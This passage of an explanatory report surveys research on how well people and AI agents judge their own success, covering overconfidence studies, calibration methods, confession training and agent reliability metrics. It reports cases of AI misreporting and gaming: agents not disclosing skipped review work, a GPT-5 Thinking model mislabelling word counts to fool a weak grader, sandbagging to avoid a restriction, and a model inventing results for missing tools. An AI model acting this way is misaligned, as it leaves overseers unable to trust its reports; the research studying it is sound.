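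The other seven comparisons showed a positive relationship. For example, doctors who rated themselves highly on language and cultural skills had more satisfied patients. Davis and colleagues call the quality of the evidence suboptimal, and counting positive and negative results gives a small study as much weight as a large one. But several studies found that the least skilled doctors and the most confident doctors rated themselves least accurately. Davis and colleagues conclude that the profession may need to rely more on external assessment.

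### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) showed that researchers had been using the word "overconfidence" for three different errors. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did. Overplacement is overrating your performance relative to other people's. Overprecision is being too sure that your belief is accurate, as when someone gives a 90% range that is too narrow.

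To measure all three at once, the study had 82 people, recruited at Carnegie Mellon University, take 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. Before and after each quiz, participants gave a probability for every possible score, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. They earned more for accurate probabilities, so they had a reason to be honest.

| Quiz difficulty | Average score | Own estimate after the quiz | Placement against another participant |
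|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | 0.48 too high |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.04 too high |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 1.36 too low |

On hard quizzes, people overestimated their scores but believed they had done worse than others. On easy quizzes, both errors reversed. At every level of difficulty, people were too sure of their estimates, an error called overprecision. The ranges they were about 90% confident in contained the true score only 73% of the time.

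Moore and Healy explain the first two errors without assuming any vanity. Before a quiz, a person expects some typical score m. Taking the quiz gives them an impression y of how they did, which is right on average but noisy. A sensible estimate combines the two:

estimate = w × m + (1 − w) × y,

where w is between 0 and 1 and is larger when the impression is noisier. The estimate therefore falls between the expected score and the true one, on average. If the quiz is harder than expected, it will be too high, and if the quiz is easier than expected, too low.

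The participants expected to score 5.36 on average. On hard quizzes, w, the weight on that expectation, must be about 0.17 to explain why people with a true score of 0.71 estimated 1.50. On easy quizzes, it is only about 0.06. This fits Moore and Healy's suggestion that people have better information about their answers to easy questions. Most people know whether they have named the capital of the United States correctly, but are less sure about a guess at the best-selling album of all time.

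People know even less about others' performance than about their own, so they rely more on prior expectations when estimating others' performance. On a hard quiz, they overestimate others' scores by more than their own and conclude that they did worse than others.

This could distort the manager's comparison between her engineer and the agent. If people judge themselves against an AI as they do against each other, the engineer may be too reluctant to hand over routine jobs and too willing to hand over hard ones. An agent is also most likely to overestimate itself on hard jobs. But Moore and Healy did not test comparisons with machines.

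In most studies of AI, researchers can't distinguish overestimation from overprecision because they ask how likely a single answer is to be right. A system that is too sure of its answer also overestimates its chance of being right. Researchers could separate the two by asking an agent how many of twenty migrations it would complete, and for a range it is 90% sure contains that number. The agent might underestimate the number but still give too narrow a range.

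### The Dunning-Kruger dispute

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), the best-known study of human self-judgement, Kruger and Dunning argue that the skills needed to perform a task are often those needed to judge it. A student who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it and then fail to see the mistake. In four studies, Kruger and Dunning gave students tests of humour, grammar and logic and asked them to estimate their results. Those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average, better than about 12% of the group, but placed themselves at the 62nd. Improving participants' skills also helped them recognise their limits, which supports the argument.

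Critics reply that this pattern could arise even if poor performers were no worse than anyone else at judging themselves. Scientific American reports that the lowest scorers thought they had beaten 62% of the test-takers, and the highest scorers thought they had beaten 68%. If nobody had any idea how they ranked and everyone guessed the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter, whose true average is the 12.5th percentile, would overestimate by 52.5 points, and the top quarter, whose true average is the 87.5th, would underestimate by 22.5. This is close to the real result.

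The example combines two well-known effects. In the better-than-average effect, people tend to rate themselves above the middle. In regression to the mean, noisy estimates tend to be less extreme than the true values, as in Moore and Healy's formula.

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) looked for signs that these two effects couldn't explain. If low ability impairs self-judgement, the errors in low scorers' self-estimates should be more widely scattered, or the relationship between self-estimates and scores should change shape at the low end. They found neither among 929 people who took an intelligence test. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) used larger samples and compared mathematical models of how people estimate their scores. The results favoured a model in which low scorers are worse at telling whether each of their answers is right. Sinkavich (1995) had also found that students who did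 badly on a college exam were worse at identifying which questions they had got right.

A weaker version of Kruger and Dunning's claim seems to hold. People with less skill are probably somewhat worse at spotting their own errors, but this explains much less of the gap between estimated and actual performance than the original graph suggests.

Comparisons between AI models need the same care. On Suvarna and colleagues' easier terminal tasks, the weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B, was far more overconfident than GLM-5.2. Nearly all of that difference comes from their success rates, because their average forecasts were only about six points apart. Two models that gave the same forecast every time would also differ in overconfidence if one succeeded less often. A principal who believed Qwen's forecast would still lose more, but its greater overconfidence doesn't prove that weak models are especially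 bad at recognizing their own failures.

Discrimination would be better evidence, but the results are mixed. In Xiao and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-72B ranked answers better than Llama3-70B, probably because it knew more of the right answers, as Kruger and Dunning's argument would predict. However, in Barkan and colleagues' first experiment, more capable models did not generally rank tasks better.

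### When people become calibrated

Weather forecasters are the usual example of people who give accurate probabilities. Murphy and Winkler (1977) found that when American forecasters gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained about 30% of the time, and the agreement was similarly close for most other probabilities. Forecasters state a number every day and soon learn whether it rained, which is rarely open to dispute. They also have measurements and computer models to work from. Their success shows that people can learn to state accurate probabilities about the weather, but it is weaker evidence that people can learn to judge themselves.

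Zell and Krizan found that feedback plays a similar role in self-judgement. The correlation between self-rated and measured ability was highest for language competence, at 0.63, and lowest for nonverbal skills, such as telling from someone's expression whether they are lying, at 0.09. People who speak a foreign language badly find out when others don't understand them, but people who misread a face usually never learn that they were wrong.

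But fast and clear feedback isn't always enough. Moore and Healy's participants learned their score after every quiz, yet their estimates of their scores didn't steadily improve over the 18 rounds. The topic and difficulty kept changing, so a score on an easy geography quiz was little help in estimating a score on a hard music quiz. Moore and Healy had predicted that feedback would help little. If people already combine their expectations and impressions sensibly, knowing their past scores won't make their impression of a new quiz any less noisy.

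The manager's engineer may migrate a database once a year, with different tables each time, and lost invoices may go unnoticed for weeks. Even an engineer with long experience may have had little chance to learn how confident to be about such work.

### People and models on the same tasks

People tend to overestimate their performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. This pattern, often called the hard-easy effect, also appears in AI. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, but all except the smallest were underconfident on science trivia and school reading questions.

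Question sets differ in many ways besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval that varies difficulty alone. Each question gives a model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age at death. American life tables give the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it could be off by up to 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

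Overconfidence rose much less with difficulty in the five models marketed as reasoning models. Michael and colleagues measured this rise on a scale where 0 means that stated confidence falls as fast as the chance of being right, and a value near 1 means that it hardly changes. The average was 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the six ordinary chat models. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996. Its confidence averaged 80% and was nearly the same whether it had a margin of one year or twenty.

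Nearly all the models guessed about equally well, so the reasoning models' advantage came almost entirely from judging their chances better. That advantage may not extend to longer work. A reasoning model can calculate the chance of dying within a range of ages, and may even have been trained on the life tables, but it has no such table for the manager's database. In Barkan and colleagues' code-repair experiment, reasoning models predicted their own success no better than other models did.

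Michael and colleagues did not test people on the same questions. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with earlier research on people, including GPT-4o with Moore and Healy's data. GPT-4o's confidence varied less with difficulty than people's did. The models' confidence also changed in stereotyped ways when they were told to answer as an expert or a layman, or as someone of a particular race, gender or age. A manager who begins a prompt with "You are a senior database engineer" may therefore raise the agent's estimate of its chances without improving them.

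Cash and colleagues made the closest comparison, giving the same tasks to people and chatbots. Neither group was clearly better overall. In one set of football predictions, ChatGPT was well calibrated, Google's Bard was marginally overconfident and people were slightly underconfident. All three were poor at telling which of their predictions would be right, with no significant differences between them.

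After finishing a task, people were better than the chatbots at adjusting their estimates of how they had done. Cash told Bittel that people who expect to get 18 questions right and get 15 will typically estimate about 16 afterwards. Moore and Healy's participants adjusted even more sharply, expecting 5.36 before an average quiz and estimating 1.50 after a hard one. The chatbots, if anything, tended to become more overconfident. Gemini 1.5 Flash raised its estimate after the sketches, though it had identified almost none of them.

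The difference doesn't hold for every model, as Claude Sonnet 3.5's estimate of its trivia score moved closer to the truth after the quiz. The models are also old. But if the pattern holds, the manager should give more weight to an engineer's revised estimate than to an agent's. The pattern is compatible with Zell and Krizan's finding that self-ratings are hardly more accurate after a task than before, because everyone can lower an inflated estimate by a similar amount, which improves the average but leaves the ranking of people unchanged.

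Don Moore, who worked on both the 2008 study and LifeEval, is now comparing people and models directly. *Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026) describes a study of overprecision. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models* describes a second study, which covers all three kinds of overconfidence. In the second study, people and models guess how others answered a survey, as in the game show *Family Feud*, and then estimate their own and others' performance. The platform is collecting predictions of that study's results until 30 November 2026. Neither study appears to have published results yet.

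### Where an agent differs from an engineer

An engineer who lost data in a migration last year will probably remember it, but a deployed model usually has no record of how its earlier jobs turned out. It may have advised on thousands of migrations without learning whether any of them worked, and its next conversation starts from the same trained network. It therefore lacks the feedback that seems to make people calibrated. The company could supply a record, but some models in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment barely changed their estimates when they had one.

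Unlike a person, an AI agent can attempt the same task repeatedly with no memory of earlier attempts, as in Suvarna and colleagues' 32 runs of each terminal task. An engineer who rehearses a migration learns from the first attempt, so "a 90% chance of success" has to refer to a group of similar jobs. With an agent, the manager could restore a copy of the database after each trial and count the successes to measure its chance of success on this particular migration.

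Evidence about an agent also applies to copies with the same model, tools and instructions, so 50 copies can share one record, while a company with 50 engineers needs a separate record for each. But the copies also share weaknesses. If one misreads a certain kind of table, the others probably will too, so asking several copies for their confidence is much less reassuring than asking several engineers.

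An agent's record also goes out of date faster. An engineer's skills change gradually, but a software provider can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and the new model may be worse in some respects. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, invented results for missing tools more often than Opus 4.5 did. If the manager keeps a record of the agent's migrations, she should note the model version and tools used for each one, and repeat some of the trials when either changes.

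## Can an AI be made a better judge of itself?

A manager can change the question she puts to an agent, or correct its answer using past results. Developers can also train the model to judge itself. All of these methods have improved AI systems' self-assessments in experiments, but some improve only the average estimate, which doesn't help the manager choose which jobs to delegate.

### Asking for bugs first

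Kaddour and colleagues compared two ways of asking a model to judge finished patches. The ordinary reviewer read a patch and estimated the probability that it was correct. Another reviewer, built on the same model, had to look for bugs before giving its estimate. One patch that failed was meant to add a missing identifier to search results in Open Library, an online book catalogue. The one-line addition looked plausible, and the ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer found that a later step would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

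Across 100 tasks, the bug-finding prompt cut the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. The longer review cost about 52 cents per patch instead of 23.

Most of the patches failed, so lowering every estimate by the same amount would also have reduced the error, but would not have helped anyone choose between patches. Kaddour and colleagues therefore measured how much the prompt lowered the estimates for good patches and for bad ones separately.

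| | Average drop, patches that passed | Average drop, patches that failed | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates almost equally for good and bad patches, so the prompt did not help it tell them apart. The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad patches and got better at distinguishing them from good ones. Perhaps GPT-5.2-Codex found something to criticise in nearly every patch, while the others more often found faults that mattered. But neither improvement was statistically significant, so the difference between models may be due to chance.

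Even with the prompt, GPT-5.2-Codex had a Brier score of 0.31 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.26, where lower is better. Always forecasting each model's overall success rate would have scored about 0.23 and 0.20. A principal who has a record of past results should therefore use it.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Platt scaling uses such a record to fit a curve from stated confidence to actual success. In one common version, s is the probability the agent states, p is the corrected probability, and

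ln(p / (1 − p)) = a × ln(s / (1 − s)) + b.

The values of a and b are those that best fit the corrected probabilities to the past results. Suppose the manager's records show that the agent succeeded at 60% of the jobs it rated at 90% and 30% of those it rated at 70%. Then a is about 0.93 and b is about −1.63, and the curve corrects a new estimate of 80% to about 41%.

Platt scaling cut the calibration error of GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. Kaddour and colleagues don't describe testing the curve on tasks they hadn't used to fit it, so it might do worse on new ones. The low error is also less useful than it sounds, because the model's estimates barely distinguished good patches from bad ones. A well-fitted curve therefore has to convert nearly all those estimates to about 35%, the model's overall success rate.

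Platt scaling can't improve the ranking because its curve normally keeps rising. If the agent gives one migration a higher chance of success than another, the corrected estimates keep that order and the AUROC stays the same. The correction also has to be based on results from similar work, since overconfidence measured on hard jobs may not apply to routine ones. The manager needs over 90 such results to measure a success rate near 60% to within ten points either way.

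Keeping a separate record for each kind of task can change the ranking, because it can lower the estimates for one kind and raise them for another. *MetaCogAgent* (Wang and Shu, 2026) combines such a record with the agent's stated confidence, weighting the confidence at 0.6 and the agent's recent success rate on that type of task at 0.4. An agent that states 90% confidence but has succeeded at half of its recent coding tasks therefore gets a combined score of 74%. When the confidence and the success rate differ by more than 30 points, the system also requires a higher combined score to let the agent proceed.

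On 700 tasks, the combined score had a calibration error of 0.087 overall and 0.132 on the hard ones. This is fairly weak evidence, because the agents were all prompted copies of GPT-4 and the researchers built the benchmark themselves from tasks that GPT-4 wrote. But the method is simple enough for the manager to copy in a spreadsheet.

### Training a model to pass on what it can't solve

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six open models (1.7 to 14 billion parameters) to decide, before answering a question, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system.

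The researchers had each model attempt every question five times to find out what it could do. They labelled a mathematics question "solve" if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question "solve" if at least three were, since guesses are more likely to be right on multiple-choice questions. They labelled all the others "delegate", meaning that the model should pass them on. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote a short rationale and a decision, and received a reward of +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 if it didn't.

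They scored the decisions with Macro-F1. Each of the two decisions gets an F1 score, which combines how often the model is right when it makes that decision with how often it makes that decision when it should. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, so a model can't score well by always choosing to solve. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after | Science, before | Science, after |
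|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Every model improved, but much of the improvement in mathematics came from telling easy kinds of question from hard ones. The questions came from three tests, ranging from school word problems to a difficult competition. Yang and colleagues shuffled each model's decisions within each test, so that it passed on the same number of questions as before but no longer chose which ones. Scores fell by only 3 to 10 points out of 100, which for the Qwen models was well under half of their gain. A manager would still benefit from an agent that recognised difficult kinds of migration, but she would be relying on something close to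 a track record for each kind.

Training can also change the ability that the model is learning to judge. When Yang and colleagues trained models to copy the correct labels, the models kept on average only about a third of their original performance in mathematics and a fifth in science. The labels described what a model could do before training, so a model could learn them well and still misjudge what it could do afterwards. Yang and colleagues therefore retested each trained model on the questions and compared its decisions with what it could now solve. The models trained by reinforcement learning kept essentially all their ability on average, probably in part because that method includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

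Researchers could avoid the problem by putting the self-assessment in a separate add-on that leaves the original model unchanged. But in these experiments, such add-ons were less accurate. Their Macro-F1 scores in mathematics were 0.62 to 0.73, compared with 0.84 to 0.85 for reinforcement learning in the same set of runs.

Some of the learning carried over to new subjects. Models trained only on mathematics or science had to decide whether to solve each of 722 Python programming problems. Before training, two Qwen models had chosen to solve every one. Training raised the smaller model's Macro-F1 from 0.36 to as much as 0.64, and the larger one's from 0.41 to as much as 0.63. They were still too willing to try. The larger model chose to solve about 90% of the problems but got only 68% right at the first attempt.

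The models' decisions followed their own success more closely than they followed OLMoE's success on the same problems. This suggests that the models had learned something specific to themselves, but OLMoE comes from another developer, and a close relative of the Qwen models would have been a stricter test. An outside predictor like the one Xiao and colleagues trained might also have learned the same patterns.

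A "solve" decision in mathematics also doesn't mean that the model is likely to succeed in a single attempt. If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, which reaches 50% when p is about 0.13. The reward therefore encourages the model to keep problems it will usually get wrong in a single attempt. That may be fine if someone can check five answers and keep the right one, but the manager needs a single migration to work, and her threshold is 85%.

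### Rewarding an honest probability

A model that gives an accurate probability is more useful than one that only answers yes or no, because each principal can apply their own threshold. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) trained a model to give an answer followed by its confidence. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between that 1 or 0 and the stated confidence.

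Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q. The squared gap is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the average reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero when q = p and negative otherwise, so stating the true probability gives the highest average score. With p = 0.6, stating 60% scores 0.36 on average, stating 90% scores 0.27 and stating 100% scores 0.20. A model that states p scores p² on average, which rises with p, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

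A scoring rule like this one, where stating the true probability gives the best average score, is called proper. Some penalties that seem sensible are not proper. If the penalty were the gap itself instead of its square, a model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.48 on average by saying 60% and only 0.40 by saying 100%.

Even a proper rule can encourage bad answers. The logarithmic penalty used in pretraining is also proper, but under it, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% scores 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19 on average. The model would score higher, at 0, by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The squared penalty avoids this problem because an answer with probability p of being right, stated with confidence p, scores p² on average, which is never below zero.

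Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. They removed some of those passages so that the model would often lack information it needed. The table shows the calibration error on those questions and on six other sets.

| Method | HotpotQA | Six other question sets |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.53 | 0.40 |
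| Reward for right answers only | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a prompt to analyse its uncertainty | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| The same, with a separate model trained to judge its answers | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Calibration training gave almost the same accuracy on HotpotQA as the ordinary reward (62.1% compared with 63.0%). It also raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, so unlike Platt scaling, it helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. Asking the model to reason about its uncertainty helped much less without the calibration reward.

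On the other question sets, the error was still 0.21, about seven times as high. The model was sometimes highly confident in several answers that could not all be right. The separate judge did nearly as well. When Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with mathematics problems, the judge ranked answers better than the model's own confidence did (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67). This is further evidence that good estimates needn't come from the AI that does the work.

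### Handing over halfway

Even a well-calibrated estimate may become outdated once the work begins. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out when an agent should stop and hand its task to a stronger system. Let q be the stronger system's chance of success, c the cost of handing over, W the cost of a wrong result compared with a right one, and r the cost of the agent's remaining steps. If the only alternative is for the agent to finish by itself, it should hand over when its chance of success falls below

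q − c/W + r/W.

The manager's engineer, who succeeds 95% of the time and costs 4, can stand in for the stronger system. A failed migration leaves the company 40 worse off than a successful one. Near the end of the job, when r is close to zero, the threshold is 0.95 − 4/40 = 0.85, the same as the manager's original threshold for delegating. If the agent's remaining steps would cost 1, the threshold rises to 0.875.

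The agent can work a little longer before deciding whether to stop. This helps when the next few steps may show whether the work is going well, so the best policy is to stop later than the formula implies. But the calculation assumes that the agent's unfinished work does no harm. An agent that stops halfway through altering the live database may leave the engineer with a harder job than the original, so the manager would want it to decide whether to continue before its first irreversible step.

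The rule also needs a good estimate of the agent's chance of success. Shaikh proves that the extra loss from using an imperfect estimate is limited by how badly calibrated the estimate is. He proposes learning it from past runs labelled as successes or failures, because a model can be confidently wrong. If stated confidence falls on good and bad runs alike, as in Kaddour and colleagues' study, it would trigger many needless handovers.

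Shaikh tried the approach on programming problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could hand problems over to a 7-billion-parameter one. Handing over partway through an answer gave better results than deciding after the answer was finished, for the same amount of computation. The estimates also got better at separating successes from failures as the model wrote. Two of his three predictions held, but he tested a constant threshold instead of the full policy, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with agents on long jobs.

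### Training models to admit failures

After the work is done, the manager needs to know about anything that went wrong, but agents often don't report it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested six models on jobs that included long reviews. In one group of incomplete reviews, the agents did not disclose what they had skipped in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model.

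OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to report such failures. After giving its main answer, the model is asked to write a separate report, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score has no effect on the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on the task can therefore keep its reward for the task and earn another for admitting that it cheated.

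OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" although the counts were wrong, which fooled a weak grader. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the word counts. As training continued, the grader became less accurate at judging the letters, but the confessions became more accurate, even though the same weak model graded them.

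*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this works because an admission is easier to produce and check than a convincing lie. A grader may struggle to find every fault in a program, but it can easily confirm one the model points out. This argument doesn't apply to a confession that claims everything went well, which can be as hard to check as the work itself.

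Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This percentage is out of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If it had misbehaved in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have concealed or missed about 22% of its failures.

Almost all the missed failures occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised that it had made a mistake. This makes confessions better at correcting false reports than at correcting poor judgement. An agent may admit that it skipped the final check on a migration, but it won't confess to dropping a column of invoices if it didn't notice doing so.

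In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after an improved version of the training. After training, a model that had misbehaved was much more likely to say plainly that it had failed to meet an objective. Its confessions got worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, where it often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid a restriction. They also warn that a model may answer honestly about the instructions on its list but leave out a problem nobody thought to ask about.

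The manager can't train a commercial agent herself, but she could ask it for a separate report, though this may not be enough. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), a model with no special training wrote a structured self-report along with its answer, and the report tended to repeat the account in the answer. Asking for the report after the work is finished might work better, but the evidence for confessions comes from models trained to give them.

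*Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in an add-on that is switched off while the model does its main work, so training the reporter can't damage the model's ability to do that work. Confession training could in theory damage that ability, because it changes the network that does the main work.

### Jobs without an answer key

Mathematics and trivia questions have known answers, so it is easy to train a model to predict its success on them. Yang and colleagues could grade five attempts at each question automatically. A developer could let an agent attempt a database migration five times on copies of the database, but each attempt might take hours, and someone would have to define success.

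A proper scoring rule rewards the model for accurately predicting whatever the grader measures. Suppose the developer's automated check confirms that every customer record has arrived in the new database but doesn't cover the records' contents. A migration that loses the invoice column would still pass. If 95% of migrations pass but only 70% are sound, training teaches the model to report 95% confidence. The model would be perfectly calibrated on the developer's check, but it would overestimate by 25 points the chance that a migration is sound, which is what the manager needs to know.

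Confession training depends less on an answer key, because its grader judges whether the report is honest and supported by evidence. OpenAI says developers could therefore use it in much more of their training. But without an answer key, the grader may miss the same mistakes the model missed, and the training then can't teach the model to notice them.

The most direct evidence on training models to forecast their success comes from small models answering short questions. The confession experiments used a frontier model, but OpenAI describes them as a small proof of concept. None of these experiments trained an agent to forecast its success on jobs lasting hours or days. Yang and colleagues' results on programming problems give some reason to expect that self-assessment can carry over to new subjects, but Damani and colleagues' results show that calibration can get much worse there. If a seller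 tells the manager that its agent has learned to recognise its limits, she should ask which jobs the agent learned from and how the developer judged whether it had succeeded at them.

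## Why is a good average not enough?

Even if training made the agent perfectly calibrated, so that its stated success rate was always right, the manager could still choose badly if she knew only that rate. An agent that succeeds at 95% of independent tasks has only a 36% chance of completing 20 of them without a failure, since 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. One failure is a nuisance if the tasks are unrelated reports, but if they are steps in a migration that any failed step would ruin, the migration will fail almost two times in three.

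A success rate also leaves out how bad each failure is. Suppose one agent gains 1 on 99.5% of tasks and loses 500 on the other 0.5%. On average it loses about 1.5 per task (0.995 − 2.5). A second agent fails at one task in ten but loses only 1 each time, so it gains 0.8 per task on average. A short trial could easily mislead the manager about which agent to choose. The first agent has a 61% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure, so she would probably see a perfect record from it and about ten failures from the second.

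Tail reliability is how rarely a system fails badly over many uses, rather than how often it succeeds on average. Pan, Hong and Xie estimate risk in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) as the probability of a violation times its average severity. They warn that the severity of agents' failures is often heavy-tailed, meaning most failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Most of the risk may then come from events too rare to appear in an ordinary test.

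### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure the aspects of reliability that an average success rate leaves out. It takes four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divides them into twelve measures. Consistency covers whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same. Robustness covers how far success drops when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions. Predictability covers the calibration, discrimination and Brier score of the agent's stated confidence. Safety covers how often the agent breaks a rule, such as a requirement to check a customer's identity, and how severe the violations are.

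They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as web research and work with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. Its results cover only 26 tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50. Each agent attempted every task five times.

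Accuracy rose steeply over the 24 months, but the overall reliability score rose only a little on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which has the team's latest results, reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable. The table shows three of the tracker's 15 agents, and each score is an average over the two benchmarks. The reliability score is the mean of the three columns before it.

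| Agent | Tasks completed | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Most reliable | 74.6% | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

The most accurate agent completed nearly five times as many tasks as the least accurate, but its reliability score was only 0.16 higher. Part of the reason is that robustness was already 0.92 for the weakest agent, which left little room to rise on the scale.

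However, about four fifths of the 0.16 came from predictability, which tends to rise with accuracy anyway. Predictability is 1 minus the Brier score, so an agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its success rate. AUROC doesn't have this flaw. The most accurate agent completed far more tasks than the least accurate one but was no better at telling which ones it had failed, with an AUROC of 0.54 compared with 0.57.

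An agent can also be consistent because it keeps failing the same tasks. Rabanser and colleagues measure whether a task's runs end the same way with (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. But five failures also score 1, which is how the least accurate agent reached 0.80, close to the most accurate agent's 0.85. Consistent failure can still help a principal, who can learn which tasks not to delegate. An agent that always succeeds at the same 60% of tasks is much easier to manage than one with a 60% chance of success at every task.

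Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed data formats, but some were sensitive to wording. The lowest score on the tracker for reworded instructions was 0.76, meaning that agent's success rate fell by about a quarter when someone phrased the same request differently. A manager who tests an agent with one carefully written prompt may therefore see worse results when her colleagues write their own.

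Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% could still have a good average. But their safety score is also an average. In Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the agent broke at least one rule on 6.4% of tasks, and its violations had an average severity of 0.6, so its safety score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.962.

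The severity scale runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for the worst, so a disaster counts only four times as much as a minor violation. An agent that committed minor violations on 15% of tasks would score about 0.96, and so would one that caused disasters on 4%. If a disaster does 500 times as much harm as a minor violation, the second agent does about 133 times as much harm per task as the first. A principal should look at the severe violations themselves and decide how much weight to give them.

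### Any success or every success

Researchers who run a task several times can report the results in two ways. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k is the chance that all of them do. The table compares two imaginary agents with the same average.

| Agent | Average success | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance on every task | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
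| Always succeeds on 80% of tasks, never on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Pass@k is the right measure when someone can pick out a good result and discard the rest, as with five drafts of a slogan. Pass^k is right when every attempt must succeed, as with an agent that handles the same kind of refund for five customers. If the manager grants a standing permission to migrate databases, she should care about pass^k, because an agent that usually fails could still have a high pass@5.

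Real agents seem to lie between the two in the table. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of repeated runs collected by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. In 83% of cases, one agent's runs on one task all succeeded or all failed, whereas about 60% would be expected if the runs were independent. This consistency makes a rehearsal more valuable. If the agent migrates a copy of the manager's database successfully, it will probably do so again, whatever its average on other people's databases.

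### How success falls as tasks get longer

METR summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR ran agents on tasks of known length, measured by the time a skilled person needs. They fitted a curve to each agent's success rate at different lengths. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which its curve shows a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. The researchers had too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon with any confidence.

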